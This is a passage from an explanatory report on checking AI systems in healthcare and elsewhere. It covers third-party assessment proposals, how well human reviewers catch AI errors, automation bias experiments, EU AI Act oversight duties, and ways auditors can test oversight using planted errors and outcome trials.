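Some American proposals would change who does the checking. Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (2026) describes several designs:

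- Independent verification organisations would certify that models meet specific claims or requirements.
- A single independent or semi-independent body would do the testing.
- A government body would assess AI systems and approve them before release.
- Outside assessors would work inside AI companies.

If companies could choose among several verification organisations, those organisations would have the same reason to be lenient as any other auditor, unless a public authority licensed them and checked their work. A single testing body would stop companies from shopping for favourable auditors, but its mistakes would affect every company at once, and it might not be able to test models as fast as developers released them. Requiring government approval before release would give the results consequences, as in Gujarat, but officials would need to decide how much risk or error to accept.

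By September 2026 these ideas had appeared in state laws, federal bills, executive actions and industry proposals. They range from audits of one narrow use, as in New York, to tests of general-purpose models, so a law that requires "third-party assessment" does not necessarily involve measuring errors. The Center for Democracy and Technology warns that a badly designed system could protect AI companies more than the public, and cites New York's law as one that seems too narrow to have changed employers' behaviour much.

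The UK has concentrated on building a market for AI assurance. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* (2025) counted more than 524 companies in this market, which added about £1 billion to the economy in 2024. It projected that their contribution could exceed £18.8 billion by 2035 if barriers to AI adoption fell. Specialist third-party firms were only a small part of the market, and the roadmap set out plans to support them and considered ways to keep quality high. The Labour government that published it left office in 2026, so these plans may change.

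More auditors would help hospitals that cannot find one, but would not by themselves make audits more honest. Gujarat had plenty of auditors, and competition among them lowered prices and rewarded leniency. A larger British market could have the same problem if AI companies choose and pay their auditors and nobody repeats the tests.

Buyers could copy parts of the Gujarat system without waiting for a law. Ten hospitals that use the same provider could pay into a common fund, draw an auditor by lot from a list of qualified firms, and have a second firm regrade a fifth of the drafts. They would need the provider's agreement to audit anything beyond their own logs, and they could make that agreement a condition of the contract.

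## How well do human reviewers catch AI errors?

The tests and audits described so far measure errors in a model's drafts. The family doctor receives the summary after a hospital doctor has reviewed it, so it contains the errors the hospital doctor missed and any they introduced.

### How many errors remain after review

Let e be the AI's error rate, c the reviewer's catch rate and f the false override rate, the share of correct outputs that the reviewer changes for the worse. The share of outputs that are wrong after review is:

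errors left = e(1 − c) + (1 − e)f

If the hospital's doctors introduced a material error into 0.5% of the 9,800 correct drafts each month, they would add 49 new errors, regardless of how many of the model's errors they caught. A doctor might, for example, change a new dose back to the one they remember.

| Catch rate | Model's errors missed | Errors introduced | Errors left in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
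| No review | 200 | 0 | 200 |
| 20% | 160 | 49 | 209 |
| 60% | 80 | 49 | 129 |
| 90% | 20 | 49 | 69 |

If doctors catch 20% of the errors, the summaries end up slightly worse than if nobody had reviewed them, because the doctors introduce more errors than they correct. At a catch rate of 24.5%, they correct as many errors as they introduce.

The break-even point rises as the model improves. If the provider cut the model's error rate to 0.5%, the model would produce 50 wrong drafts a month. Doctors who caught 60% of them would miss 20 and introduce about 50 new errors, so their review would raise the total from 50 to about 70. To benefit from review, the hospital would also have to lower the false override rate.

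A second doctor with the same rates would reduce the 129 remaining errors to about 101. That assumes the errors the first doctor missed are no harder to spot than the others, which is optimistic.

### Telling right from wrong, and being ready to object

A doctor may miss an error in an AI draft because it looks fine, or may have doubts and sign anyway. Signal detection theory, a branch of psychology, separates these two causes. In *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*, Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024) apply the theory to people who supervise AI and argue that effective oversight requires them to both detect errors reliably and intervene effectively.

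In this theory, every draft makes the doctor suspicious to some degree. Wrong drafts arouse more suspicion on average, but some correct drafts look more suspicious than some wrong ones. The doctor objects when suspicion passes a threshold, called the criterion, which is lower for doctors who are readier to object. Discrimination, written d′, is the difference between the average suspicion aroused by wrong drafts and by correct ones, measured in standard deviations.

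*Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026), a paper on testing how well people work with AI, gives formulas for both. In the hospital's terms, they are:

d′ = z(c) − z(f)

criterion = −½ × [z(c) + z(f)]

Here z converts a percentage into the corresponding point on a standard bell curve. For a doctor with a 60% catch rate and a 0.5% false override rate, d′ is 0.25 − (−2.58), or 2.83. The same doctor could be more or less ready to object without becoming any better at telling right from wrong:

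| Readiness to object | Catch rate | False override rate | Errors left in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 40% | 0.1% | 130 |
| Medium | 60% | 0.5% | 129 |
| High | 78% | 2% | 240 |

The most suspicious version of this doctor catches the most errors but leaves 240 in the drafts, more than if nobody had reviewed them. The best possible threshold would leave about 123, and only a better ability to tell errors from correct work could reduce the number further. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* warns that a test which scores only the errors people catch rewards suspicion. A hospital that ranked its doctors by catch rate would put the most suspicious one first.

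These figures assume that the doctor changes every draft that seems suspicious enough. A doctor who checked the patient's chart first would often find that the draft was right and lose some time rather than introduce an error.

*Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (2026) argues that an AI recommendation also affects how much evidence people consider sufficient. Automation bias, the tendency to accept an automated suggestion even when the available evidence contradicts it, can therefore affect people who are able to spot the AI's error.

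### Radiologists and wrong suggestions

Researchers usually measure automation bias by planting errors, so that they know which suggestions are wrong. In *Automation Bias in Mammography*, Dratsch, Chen and colleagues (2023) asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms on a standard scale of suspicion for cancer. The radiologists saw suggested ratings that supposedly came from an AI system. The first ten were correct, which gave the radiologists reason to trust the system. Of the next 40, 12 were wrong.

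| Radiologists' experience | Rated correctly when the suggestion was right | Rated correctly when it was wrong | Overall error rate, by the formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% | 38% |
| Moderate | 81.3% | 24.8% | 36% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% | 29% |

The last column applies the residual-error formula to the 40 test cases. Someone who accepted every suggestion would have been wrong 30% of the time. The two less experienced groups did worse than that, and the very experienced radiologists did barely better.

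The experiment compares ratings made after right suggestions with ratings made after wrong ones, not with unaided ratings, so the gap includes any help the radiologists got from right suggestions. Rating a mammogram also takes more judgement than comparing a dose with a chart, and the radiologists gave a different rating about a fifth of the time even when the suggestion was right.

Experience protected reviewers better against AI errors in a smaller study. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, nine readers looked for bulging blood vessels on 20 brain scans, with and without AI. False AI findings cut the share of scans that inexperienced readers rated as unremarkable from 63.3% to 23.3%, while the share for very experienced readers stayed at 63.3%.

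An AI system can also mislead people by failing to flag something. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* reports a 2026 study in which ten readers examined 60 cases without AI and, six weeks later, with a commercial AI tool. When the tool missed a cancer, the readers' median sensitivity fell from 71% without it to 39% with it. They also looked at these images slightly less intently.

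But when the tool flagged something harmless, the readers did better with AI than without it, correctly clearing 39% of cases instead of 21%. They may have become less ready to call a patient back whenever they had AI support. However, they always read without AI first, so practice may also have helped.

If this pattern holds for text, omissions in the hospital's drafts may be especially hard to catch, because a missing allergy, unlike a wrong dose, gives the doctor nothing in the draft to question.

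### Doctors given faulty advice by a language model

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* describes a randomised trial in Pakistan in 2025. Forty-four physicians, who had all completed 20 hours of AI training, had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases. They could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. For half the physicians, the researchers had planted errors in three of the six recommendations.

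Physicians given the unaltered recommendations scored 84.9% for diagnostic reasoning, compared with 73.3% for those given the faulty ones. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 14 percentage points. Physicians' first-choice diagnosis was correct in 90.5% of cases with the unaltered recommendations and 76.1% with the faulty ones.

These averages include the three cases with sound advice. If both groups did equally well on those, physicians in the group given faulty advice chose the right diagnosis in about 62% of the cases where the advice was wrong. That is much better than the radiologists did, but some physicians may not have read the advice, since consulting it was voluntary.

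People can also make the same mistake as an AI system without seeing its answer. Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro (2026), in *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations*, had 13 Spanish family doctors carry out 260 consultations with simulated patients. An AI assistant followed every consultation, but the doctors could see its suggestions in only about half. When the assistant was wrong, the doctors' first diagnosis matched its suggestion in 55.8% of the consultations where they could see it and 38.8% of those where they could not.

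On these figures, doctors might have made more than two-thirds of the errors they shared with the AI even without seeing its suggestions, because difficult cases led both to wrong answers. The remaining difference of 17 points was not statistically significant. Doctors who saw the suggestions also did better overall. They included the right diagnosis among their top three in 74.6% of cases, compared with 62.3% without the suggestions. One of the researchers is affiliated with the company that makes the assistant.

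Reliance on AI also varies between professions and tasks. In the pilot study *Clinicians’ Trust in AI-Based Clinical Recommendations Across Controlled Primary Care–Style Clinical Vignettes*, participants, most of them nurses, accepted half of the incorrect recommendations. The paper also describes a 2025 study of 223 dermatologists, who relied little on AI advice and followed it more when it was correct.

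### Teachers and the AI label

These experiments don't show whether people defer to AI in particular or to advice in general. Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026), in *Why do experts miss AI's errors?*, tested this with 1,339 Greek teachers. Each teacher saw a student's exercise with a mark of 5 out of 10, supposedly given by either a colleague or an AI system. A checklist showed which of the five answers were correct. The fair mark was 8 for some teachers and 2 for others, so the 5 was either too harsh or too lenient. The teachers then gave their own mark.

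The study measured the "grading fairness gap", the distance between the teacher's mark and the fair one. When the original mark was too harsh, this gap was 22% larger if the mark was labelled as an AI's rather than a colleague's, according to a statistical model that adjusts for differences between the teachers. The unadjusted average gaps were about 1.6 points for an AI mark and 1.4 for a colleague's, a difference of 14%. When the original mark was too lenient, the label made no significant difference.

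The checklist made the fair mark easy to work out, so the experiment mostly measured how ready teachers were to object to a harsh one. Even when the harsh mark was attributed to a colleague, teachers' final marks were on average 1.4 points from the fair one, almost half of the original three-point error. Attributing the mark to AI added about 0.3 points to that gap, so most of it would have existed without AI.

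The label had the clearest effect on teachers who were younger, had postgraduate degrees or felt confident with technology. Goulas and colleagues caution that some of the differences between groups could be due to chance.

*Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of AI in medical diagnosis, describes an experiment in which the same wrong advice reduced physicians' accuracy to a similar extent whether it came from an AI system or a human expert. Senior doctors who sign drafts written by an AI model would probably still miss many errors if junior doctors wrote the drafts instead.

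### When people and AI do well together

In a 2024 meta-analysis of 106 experiments, Vaccaro and colleagues found that people working with AI did better on average than people alone, but worse than the better of people alone or AI alone. Signal detection theory offers one explanation. If the AI is right more often than the reviewer, many of the reviewer's objections will be mistaken unless the reviewer is good at recognising the AI's errors. In the model used in *Beyond AI advice* (2026), accepting more of the AI's advice improves results when the AI is more accurate than the reviewer.

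Sánchez reviews a trial that fits this pattern. Fifty physicians worked through complex written cases, and those with access to GPT-4 scored 76%, compared with 74% for those without it. GPT-4 alone scored 92%. The trial did not show why the physicians gained so little from a model that outperformed them.

The results are much better for breast cancer screening. In a Swedish trial of about 106,000 women, radiologists with AI support found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 under the standard method, in which two radiologists read each mammogram. Both methods correctly cleared 98.5% of healthy women. These figures include any harm from automation bias, because the trial compared the final results of the two methods.

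Sánchez suggests that the difference may come from how easily people can check the AI's output. A radiologist can look at a marked spot on an image, but checking a diagnosis takes much the same reasoning as making one. No trial in the review tested this idea. If it is right, doctors should catch more wrong doses when each dose in a summary links to the relevant entry in the notes.

Evidence from ordinary clinical work is also more encouraging than most of the laboratory results. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* (Tao, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial with 2,069 patients and 111 specialists at two Chinese hospitals. In two of the three groups, a chatbot interviewed patients before their appointments and wrote the specialist a report with possible diagnoses.

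A classification program could barely do better than chance at distinguishing the specialists' notes on patients who had used the chatbot from notes on patients who had not. Copying the chatbot should have made the notes look different, so Tao and colleagues consider this compelling evidence that the specialists did not directly adopt the AI's text.

The result is evidence against wholesale copying, but it does not show how often the specialists caught errors. If 2% of the chatbot's reports contained a wrong diagnosis and the specialists copied every one, then among the 691 patients who used the chatbot on their own, only about 14 notes would be affected, too few for the program to notice. The specialists also met each patient after reading the report, which gave them a separate source of evidence.

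### Warnings and accuracy ratings

The simplest remedy is to tell people that the AI makes mistakes. *Warning people about the risk of AI error mitigates human acquisition* (Vicente and Matute, 2026) tested this in three experiments. Participants judged whether images of tissue samples showed an invented disease, first with the help of an AI system that made systematic errors and then without it.

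In the first experiment, one group read that the AI was wrong 20% of the time, and another read the equivalent statement that it was right 80% of the time. The group told about the errors followed fewer wrong suggestions and repeated fewer of the AI's mistakes when it later worked without the AI. In the second experiment, a general warning about AI errors and biases also reduced how often people repeated the AI's mistakes after they stopped using it.

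The warning reduced the harm from a faulty AI system but did not eliminate it. In the third experiment, people who had AI help and a warning still made more errors than a group that worked without AI from the start.

A general warning may also just make reviewers more suspicious, which would raise the false override rate along with the catch rate. Telling them which outputs to doubt would be more useful. Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, tried this with 72 physicians trained in AI. The physicians assessed six cases with recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1, and three of the recommendations contained planted errors. Half also saw the model's benchmark accuracy and, for each case, an accuracy rating with a traffic light. Each rating was the average of ratings from three other language models.

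Physicians who saw these cues scored 7.6 percentage points higher (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). The trial tested the benchmark figure and the ratings together, so it cannot show how much each contributed. The three models may also detect planted errors more easily than natural ones, because different language models might make the same natural errors.

The hospital could build a similar traffic light from the automatic grader described earlier, which flags 160 of the 200 wrong drafts. Suppose doctors caught 80% of the errors in flagged drafts but only 20% in unflagged drafts, because a green light reassured them. They would catch 128 + 8 = 136 errors, raising the catch rate from 60% to 68%. But they would be less likely than before to catch the 40 errors that the grader missed.

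### Explanations

An explanation might help a reviewer find the faulty step in an AI's reasoning, or it might make a wrong answer more convincing. In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) had 101 American radiologists each diagnose 20 cases. One group had no AI support. The others saw GPT-4's answer as a single diagnosis, a ranked list of five diagnoses with short justifications, or a diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning.

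The radiologists who saw step-by-step reasoning did best, with accuracy 12.2 percentage points higher than without AI and 7.2 points higher than with a single diagnosis. Spitzer and colleagues conclude that the reasoning helped radiologists identify and correct the model's errors.

However, the model was also right more often when it wrote out its reasoning: 80% of the time, against 75% when it gave a single diagnosis and 65% for the first item when it gave a list. Step-by-step reasoning still had an advantage after statistical adjustment for this difference. But it had no significant effect in the cases where the model's correctness was the same in every format. Restricting the analysis to those cases also excluded the ones where the AI's help could have made the most difference.

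The clearest evidence about catching errors comes from cases where the model's diagnosis and explanation were both wrong. Radiologists followed the model in 30.4% of these cases when it gave step-by-step reasoning and 30.6% when it gave a single diagnosis, so the reasoning barely helped them catch errors. When it gave a ranked list of diagnoses, they followed its wrong first choice 80% of the time. These percentages come from only a few cases, but they suggest that a list of alternatives can make a wrong answer more persuasive.

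Vicente and Matute cite studies in which explanations reduced overreliance on AI and others in which they increased it. They also note that in Vaccaro and colleagues' meta-analysis, explanations made no significant difference to how well people and AI performed together.

### Judging before seeing the AI's answer

Reviewers might rely less on an AI system if they formed their own view first. In *Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases* (Yu, Chen and colleagues, 2025), 28 physicians each diagnosed five cases before seeing a language model's ten suggestions. They could then revise their diagnoses, and revise them again after reading the model's reasoning.

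The suggestions helped the less experienced physicians but made no significant difference to the specialists. When the model's list left out the correct diagnosis, physicians often failed to improve and some did worse than before, so judging first did not fully protect them. All the physicians judged before seeing the list, so the study cannot show whether seeing it first would have led to more mistakes.

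*Beyond AI advice* proposes a larger change, in which the person and the AI judge separately and a rule combines their answers. The AI's suggestion then cannot sway the person. This is easier for a yes-or-no question than for a written summary. If the hospital's doctors wrote every summary before seeing the draft, the model would save them no time. They could instead list the patient's medicines and allergies from the notes and have a program compare the list with the draft.

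### Training

It is unclear how much training helps. All the physicians in the Pakistani trial had completed 20 hours of training, and the faulty recommendations still lowered their scores. But Sánchez points out that the trial had no untrained group, so it cannot show whether training reduced the effect.

Megalokonomou, one of the researchers behind the teacher experiment, argues in Monash Business School's *AI blind spot* that telling people AI can be wrong is not enough. She says training should show them how and when their own judgement is likely to fail. Her team is developing such a programme for teachers.

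### Laboratory error rates and time limits

The AI systems in these experiments were wrong far more often than most systems in use, so the results exaggerate the total harm. The AI's suggestions were wrong 30% of the time in the main part of the radiologists' test and 50% of the time for physicians given faulty advice, compared with 2% of drafts at the hospital. If the 14-point drop in the physicians' scores came entirely from the half of cases with wrong advice, scores in those cases fell by 28 points. If only 2% of cases had wrong advice, the average score would fall by about 0.6 points.

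But the high error rates probably make reviewers look more vigilant than they would be in ordinary work. According to signal detection theory, reviewers should object less readily when errors are rare, because otherwise most of their objections would be mistaken. The hospital doctor with a d′ of 2.83 is equally good at telling right from wrong at any error rate. But with the threshold for objecting set to leave as few errors as possible, this doctor would catch about 87% of errors when 30% of drafts are wrong and only about 52% when 2% are wrong.

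Doctors also use a system for much longer than participants in an experiment do. In the mammography experiment, ten correct suggestions were enough to establish trust, whereas a hospital doctor would see 49 correct drafts for every wrong one, month after month. However, the radiologists in that experiment might have been more careful if their ratings had affected patients.

Time limits matter too. The Pakistani trial allowed an average of 12.5 minutes per case, while the specialists in the Chinese trial spent about 15 seconds on each chatbot report. Goulas and colleagues note that time pressure and fatigue could make people rely more on AI or more on their own judgement. For discharge summaries, doctors probably catch fewer errors when they have less time, because they have to read the notes to find what the draft got wrong or left out. At ten minutes each, reviewing all 10,000 drafts would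 take almost 1,700 hours a month. If the hospital's doctors have only two minutes per draft, a catch rate measured with ten minutes is likely to be too high.

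## Can an auditor check that human oversight works?

A hospital cannot rely on a published experiment to know how often its doctors catch the software's errors, because the rate depends on its own doctors, software and time limits. Someone has to check the oversight where it takes place. Regulators will face the same task when the EU AI Act's postponed duties begin, because the Act requires effective human oversight of high-risk systems.

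### What the EU AI Act requires

Under Article 14, providers must design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively during use. The European Commission's *Article 14*, an online copy of the text, lists what the overseers must be able to do, as far as is appropriate and proportionate:

- understand the system's capacities and limitations, and monitor it for malfunctions and unexpected results
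- remain aware of automation bias
- interpret the output correctly
- decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output
- intervene in its operation or bring it safely to a halt, for example with a stop button

Under Article 14 of the EU AI Act, the provider must build oversight measures into the system, identify measures for the deployer to carry out, or both. Under Article 26, the deployer must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. If the hospital's summary-writing system were classed as high-risk, the provider might link each dose to the patient's notes, while the hospital would choose and train the doctors and give them time to review. Neither article sets a minimum share of errors that reviewers must catch.

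Automation bias is the only psychological bias named in the AI Act. In *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, Laux and Ruschemeier (2025) point out that the Act explicitly requires the provider, who controls the screen design and the instructions, to enable awareness of this bias. But tiredness, workload and the work environment also contribute to it, and the deployer has more influence over those. Laux and Ruschemeier consider it plausible that deployers share the duty, because Article 26 requires competence and training, but this is not stated in the Act.

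The duty would be hard to enforce against either the provider or the deployer, because awareness is a state of mind and a provider might argue that a warning on the screen was enough. Laux and Ruschemeier reject this argument because Article 14 requires oversight to be effective. In their view, if automation bias occurs, it could be evidence that the provider or deployer failed in its duty.

One bad decision rarely proves automation bias. A doctor who signs a wrong summary may have trusted the model too much or may have misread the notes. Automation bias is a tendency, so showing it requires evidence from many decisions, and an experiment that recreates the doctor's working conditions would probably be too slow and expensive for a court case. Laux and Ruschemeier therefore expect courts to rely on expert witnesses, who could examine the information reviewers received and the time stamps on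 their decisions.

In some fields, people also disagree about which decisions were wrong. Suppose the provider of a hiring tool uses the four-fifths rule to define unfairness. The tool invites four of ten men and three of ten women to interviews, so the women's impact ratio is 0.75, below the rule's threshold of 0.8. An overseer who studies the applications might still consider the selection fair. Nobody could show that automation bias had distorted this judgement without first settling what a fair selection would have been.

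### Four conditions and three layers

Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, argue that an overseer is effective if and only if four conditions hold. An auditor could look for evidence of each one at the hospital:

| Condition | What it means for the doctor | What an auditor could check |
|---|---|---|
| Causal power | Can correct a draft or refuse to sign it | Whether a test correction appears in the final letter |
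| Epistemic access | Knows enough to recognise a risk and deal with it | Whether the doctor can open the notes and describe the model's common errors |
| Self-control | Can choose to check a draft properly and follow through | Shift lengths, workload and interruptions |
| Fitting intentions | Wants to find errors, not just clear the queue | Whether the hospital rewards speed, and what doctors say in confidential interviews |

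The conditions are most useful for diagnosing why oversight fails. If the software discards doctors' corrections, for example, the doctors lack causal power and more training will not help. But an auditor cannot easily use them to prove that oversight works. Epistemic access includes knowing when a risk is present, so the auditor has to measure how often doctors notice errors in the drafts.

People other than the doctor who signs also oversee the AI. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes three layers of oversight. Real-time oversight deals with individual outputs, for example when a doctor corrects a dose. Systemic oversight looks for patterns across many outputs, for example when a safety team notices that errors have doubled and returns to version 4.2. Compliance oversight enforces laws and contracts, for example when a compliance officer requires the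 provider to fix the fault.

Gaube and colleagues also describe three increasingly demanding standards of effectiveness. Handover means people can take over when the AI system fails or reaches its limits. Error detection means they recognise bad outputs and decide whether to override them. Synergy means they rely on the system only when it is right, up to the point where people and AI together do better than either alone.

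An auditor needs to know which standard applies. Doctors who catch 20% of the model's errors are detecting errors, but they don't achieve synergy if they introduce more errors than they correct, as in the earlier example.

Gaube and colleagues offer a template that auditors can use to document who monitors a system, what information they receive and when they can intervene. They tried it on hiring, air traffic control, insulin delivery and medical diagnosis. In the hiring case, it showed that responsibility could become blurred between two overseers. A completed template can expose such gaps, but it does not measure how many errors overseers catch. Gaube and colleagues list the evaluation of oversight as an unsolved problem.

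### From checklists to tests

*How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (Langer, Lazar and Baum, 2025) describes a range of possible audits, from simple checklists to experiments. An auditor using a checklist might ask whether overseers know that they tend to overtrust AI, whether they have had adequate training and whether the system has a stop button. In an experiment, the auditor would have them oversee the system for a set time and measure whether they detected errors and intervened correctly.

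Checklists are cheap, and an auditor can use similar ones for many organisations. Experiments need specialists, and the results may not apply to another workplace, or to the same one after a change of staff or software. Langer and colleagues suggest combining the two, for example by running an experiment when a checklist gives an unclear result. But poor oversight can also clearly pass a checklist. The hospital could satisfy all three items above with a catch rate of 20%.

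Organisations may not even use a checklist. According to a commentary from IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, teams often point to an organisational chart as proof of human oversight and assume this is enough.

An audit that confirms only that a person is present can do harm. *Human oversight of AI*, an In-Mind essay by researchers in the field, describes studies in which people felt more comfortable with AI when a human was involved. Both the person's presence and the audit can therefore increase trust in a system without making its results more accurate.

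An auditor has six main kinds of evidence to choose from:

| Evidence | What it can show | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Written policy | Who is responsible and what they may do | Whether they do it |
| Training records | Who attended, and perhaps who passed a test | Whether they catch errors at work |
| Time per case | That some reviews were too short to be thorough | Whether longer reviews were thorough |
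| Override rate | How often reviewers change an output | How many errors they miss |
| Planted errors | The catch rate for errors like the planted ones | The catch rate for other errors |
| Outcome trial | Whether one arrangement gives better results than another | Which part of it made the difference |

Time per case is better evidence of bad oversight than of good oversight. If a doctor signed 40 summaries at 15 seconds each, an auditor could reasonably conclude that the doctor had not compared them with the notes. A long review time proves little, because the log does not record whether the doctor was reading.

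### Why a low override rate proves little

Suppose the log shows that doctors made material changes to 60 of the month's 10,000 drafts, an override rate of 0.6%. The hospital might take this as a sign that the model is good. At least three explanations fit:

| Explanation | Wrong drafts | Errors caught | Errors missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good model, attentive doctors | 75 | 60 | 15 |
| Weaker model, inattentive doctors | 200 | 60 | 140 |
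| Weaker model, doctors who change only correct drafts | 200 | 0 | 200 |

In the last case, the doctors' changes could introduce up to 60 errors. A higher override rate would be just as ambiguous, because it could mean the doctors had become more careful, the model had become worse, or the doctors were making more unnecessary changes.

To tell these cases apart, the auditor needs to know which drafts were wrong. The auditor could check 1,000 ordinary drafts against the notes and then look at what the doctors did with them. But at a 2% error rate, these drafts would contain only about 20 errors. If the doctors caught 12 of the 20, the catch rate would be 60%, with an exact 95% confidence interval of 36% to 81%. Checking the drafts at ten minutes each would take 167 hours and still leave that wide range.

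### Planted errors

An auditor can learn more from fewer drafts by planting errors in them. In a non-binding guide to Article 14, Spain's AI supervisory agency, AESIA (2025), suggests including a "forced error mode" in the system to test users' judgement and whether they trust the system too much. It also recommends testing what people have learned in their training.

At the hospital, the auditor could take 50 drafts that other doctors had confirmed as correct, insert one material error into each and mix them with the month's ordinary work. After a doctor finished with one of these drafts, the software would hold the letter, record whether the doctor had fixed the error and send the correct version.

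Suppose the doctors catch 30 of the 50 errors. That gives a catch rate of 60%, with an exact 95% interval of about 45% to 74%. If the rate holds for the 200 drafts the model gets wrong each month, the doctors miss about 80 of them, though the number could plausibly be from about 50 to 110.

Narrowing the interval to about five percentage points on either side would take roughly 370 planted errors. To show that its doctors caught at least 90% of errors, the hospital would need them to catch 29 out of 29. The test is also much more informative about the hospital than about individual doctors, because 50 planted errors split among 25 doctors amount to two each.

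The planted errors need to resemble the model's own. Suppose half the model's errors are wrong doses and half are omissions, and doctors catch 80% of the wrong doses but only 20% of the omissions. Their overall catch rate is 50%, but a test that used only wrong doses would put it at 80%. The auditor could avoid this by copying real errors from the hospital's October test. Neither the hospital nor the provider should choose the errors, since either could improve the result by planting obvious ones.

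An auditor cannot use the planted errors to measure false overrides, because every draft that contains one is wrong. Instead, someone has to check the changes doctors make to ordinary drafts against the notes. With a catch rate of 60% and a false override rate of 0.5%, doctors would make about 169 material changes a month, which would take about 28 hours to check.

### The ethics of testing reviewers

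The most serious objection to planted errors is the risk to patients. In the example, 20 planted errors get past the doctors, and the hospital has to stop every one before the letter goes out. The hospital could remove this risk by using old cases in a training session, but the doctors would know they were being tested and would probably read more carefully than usual.

Testing doctors in secret could also damage their trust in the hospital. A reasonable compromise is to tell them that the hospital plants errors, but not when or where. Article 26 requires employers to inform workers and their representatives before using a high-risk system at work, so the hospital could explain its tests at the same time. It should also explain how it will use the results. If doctors expected punishment for each missed error, they might change anything that looked slightly unusual, and the false override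 rate would rise.

Doctors who know that the hospital plants errors to test them may become more vigilant. If the hospital does this only during the audit, the measured catch rate may be higher than the rate for the rest of the year. Planting errors all year makes the measured rate more realistic, because the extra vigilance becomes part of normal oversight. Airport security services use a similar method, adding images of weapons to X-rays of real bags.

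The number of planted errors also matters, because reviewers object more readily when errors are common. Planting 50 in a month would raise the share of wrong drafts only from 2% to about 2.5%, a change doctors would hardly notice.

### The Swedish mammography trial

Another approach is to compare final outcomes instead of measuring the catch rate, as the Swedish breast-screening trial did. Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026) published the trial's final results in January in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*. Between April 2021 and December 2022, the researchers randomly assigned almost 106,000 women to standard screening by two radiologists or to screening with AI support. According to Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening*, the AI system gave each mammogram a risk score, which determined whether one or two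 radiologists read it. The system also marked suspicious findings for them.

To calculate the share of cancers each method detected, the researchers had to find out which ones it had missed. They followed the women for two years and counted interval cancers, which are diagnosed after a normal screening result and before the next round. There were 82 in the group with AI support and 93 in the group screened by the standard method. The published percentages imply that screening found about 338 cancers with AI support and 262 with the standard method, so radiologists detected 80.5% of cancers (338 of 420) and 73.8% (262 of 355), respectively.

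A difference that large would be unlikely to arise by chance (p = 0.031). AI support also reduced the radiologists' reading work by 44% and did not increase false alarms. The rate of interval cancers was 12% lower with AI support, but the 95% confidence interval ran from 35% lower to 18% higher. The researchers could therefore rule out an increase of more than 20%, the limit they had set in advance, but could not show that the rate had fallen. This matters because a higher detection rate can also come from finding slow-growing cancers that would never have caused harm.

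For a health service considering the same arrangement, the trial is much stronger evidence than a training record or an override rate. But it does not show how many of the AI system's mistakes the radiologists caught. It also had no group screened by AI alone, so it cannot show whether people and AI together did better than the AI would have by itself.

Such a trial takes years and a very large number of participants. The final results came almost five years after the first women enrolled. *Large Mammography Study Suggests Adjunctive AI May Have an Impact* (Hall, 2026) reports that the trial used version 1.7.0 of an AI program called Transpara. If the hospital's provider released a new model every month, it would release 57 versions in the same time.

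The hospital would struggle to run a trial that measured harm to patients. If one wrong summary in 20 harms someone, unreviewed drafts would harm 0.1% of patients, and review might reduce this to 0.065%. To have an 80% chance of detecting that difference, the trial would need more than 100,000 patients in each group, or 21 months of the hospital's summaries. Half the patients would also get summaries that no doctor had checked, which an ethics committee would be unlikely to accept. The hospital could more easily compare two ways of reviewing, such as with and without links to the notes, and count errors instead of injuries.

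In other settings, a trial of any size may be useless. If people disagree about the right answer, as they often do in hiring, researchers have no agreed outcome to count. If the danger is a rare disaster, such as a power grid failure, the trial might end without any cases in either group.

### When nobody can check every output

Reviewing every output can be impractical even when the outputs are short. In *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (Faas, Kerstan and colleagues, 2025), experts in psychology and computer science had 20 minutes to oversee an AI system's grading of 82 student answers, less than 15 seconds for each. Many tried to check every answer and found this ineffective and frustrating. They had a better experience when they looked for the system's typical weaknesses or focused on borderline cases.

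AI agents make the problem worse because they take many steps for each result. Suppose the hospital replaced its model with an agent that also booked appointments and ordered medicines, taking 30 actions per patient. Checking the resulting 300,000 actions a month, at one minute each, would take 5,000 hours.

Software developers already work with such agents. Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026), in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, interviewed 17 experienced developers in July and August 2025. The developers set limits for the agents in advance, planned the work with them and reviewed the results, but rarely watched them work. One developer read every line of code before approving it. Others relied on shortcuts:

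- They assumed that an agent had followed its plan, and checked the plan instead of the work.
- They treated code as correct if it passed its tests.
- They skimmed the code or the agent's summary for anything that looked wrong.
- They trusted the agent when they did not know the subject well enough to judge.

Dhanorkar and colleagues regard these shortcuts as necessary adaptations because agents produce so much code and developers may have to review it again after every correction. The researchers and 12 of the 17 developers worked at Microsoft, so the findings may not be typical. The developers gave their agents fairly small tasks, and longer ones would probably make full review even less practical. For systems of several interacting agents, Gaube and colleagues warn that real-time oversight may not be feasible and that developers may need to build in limits before release.

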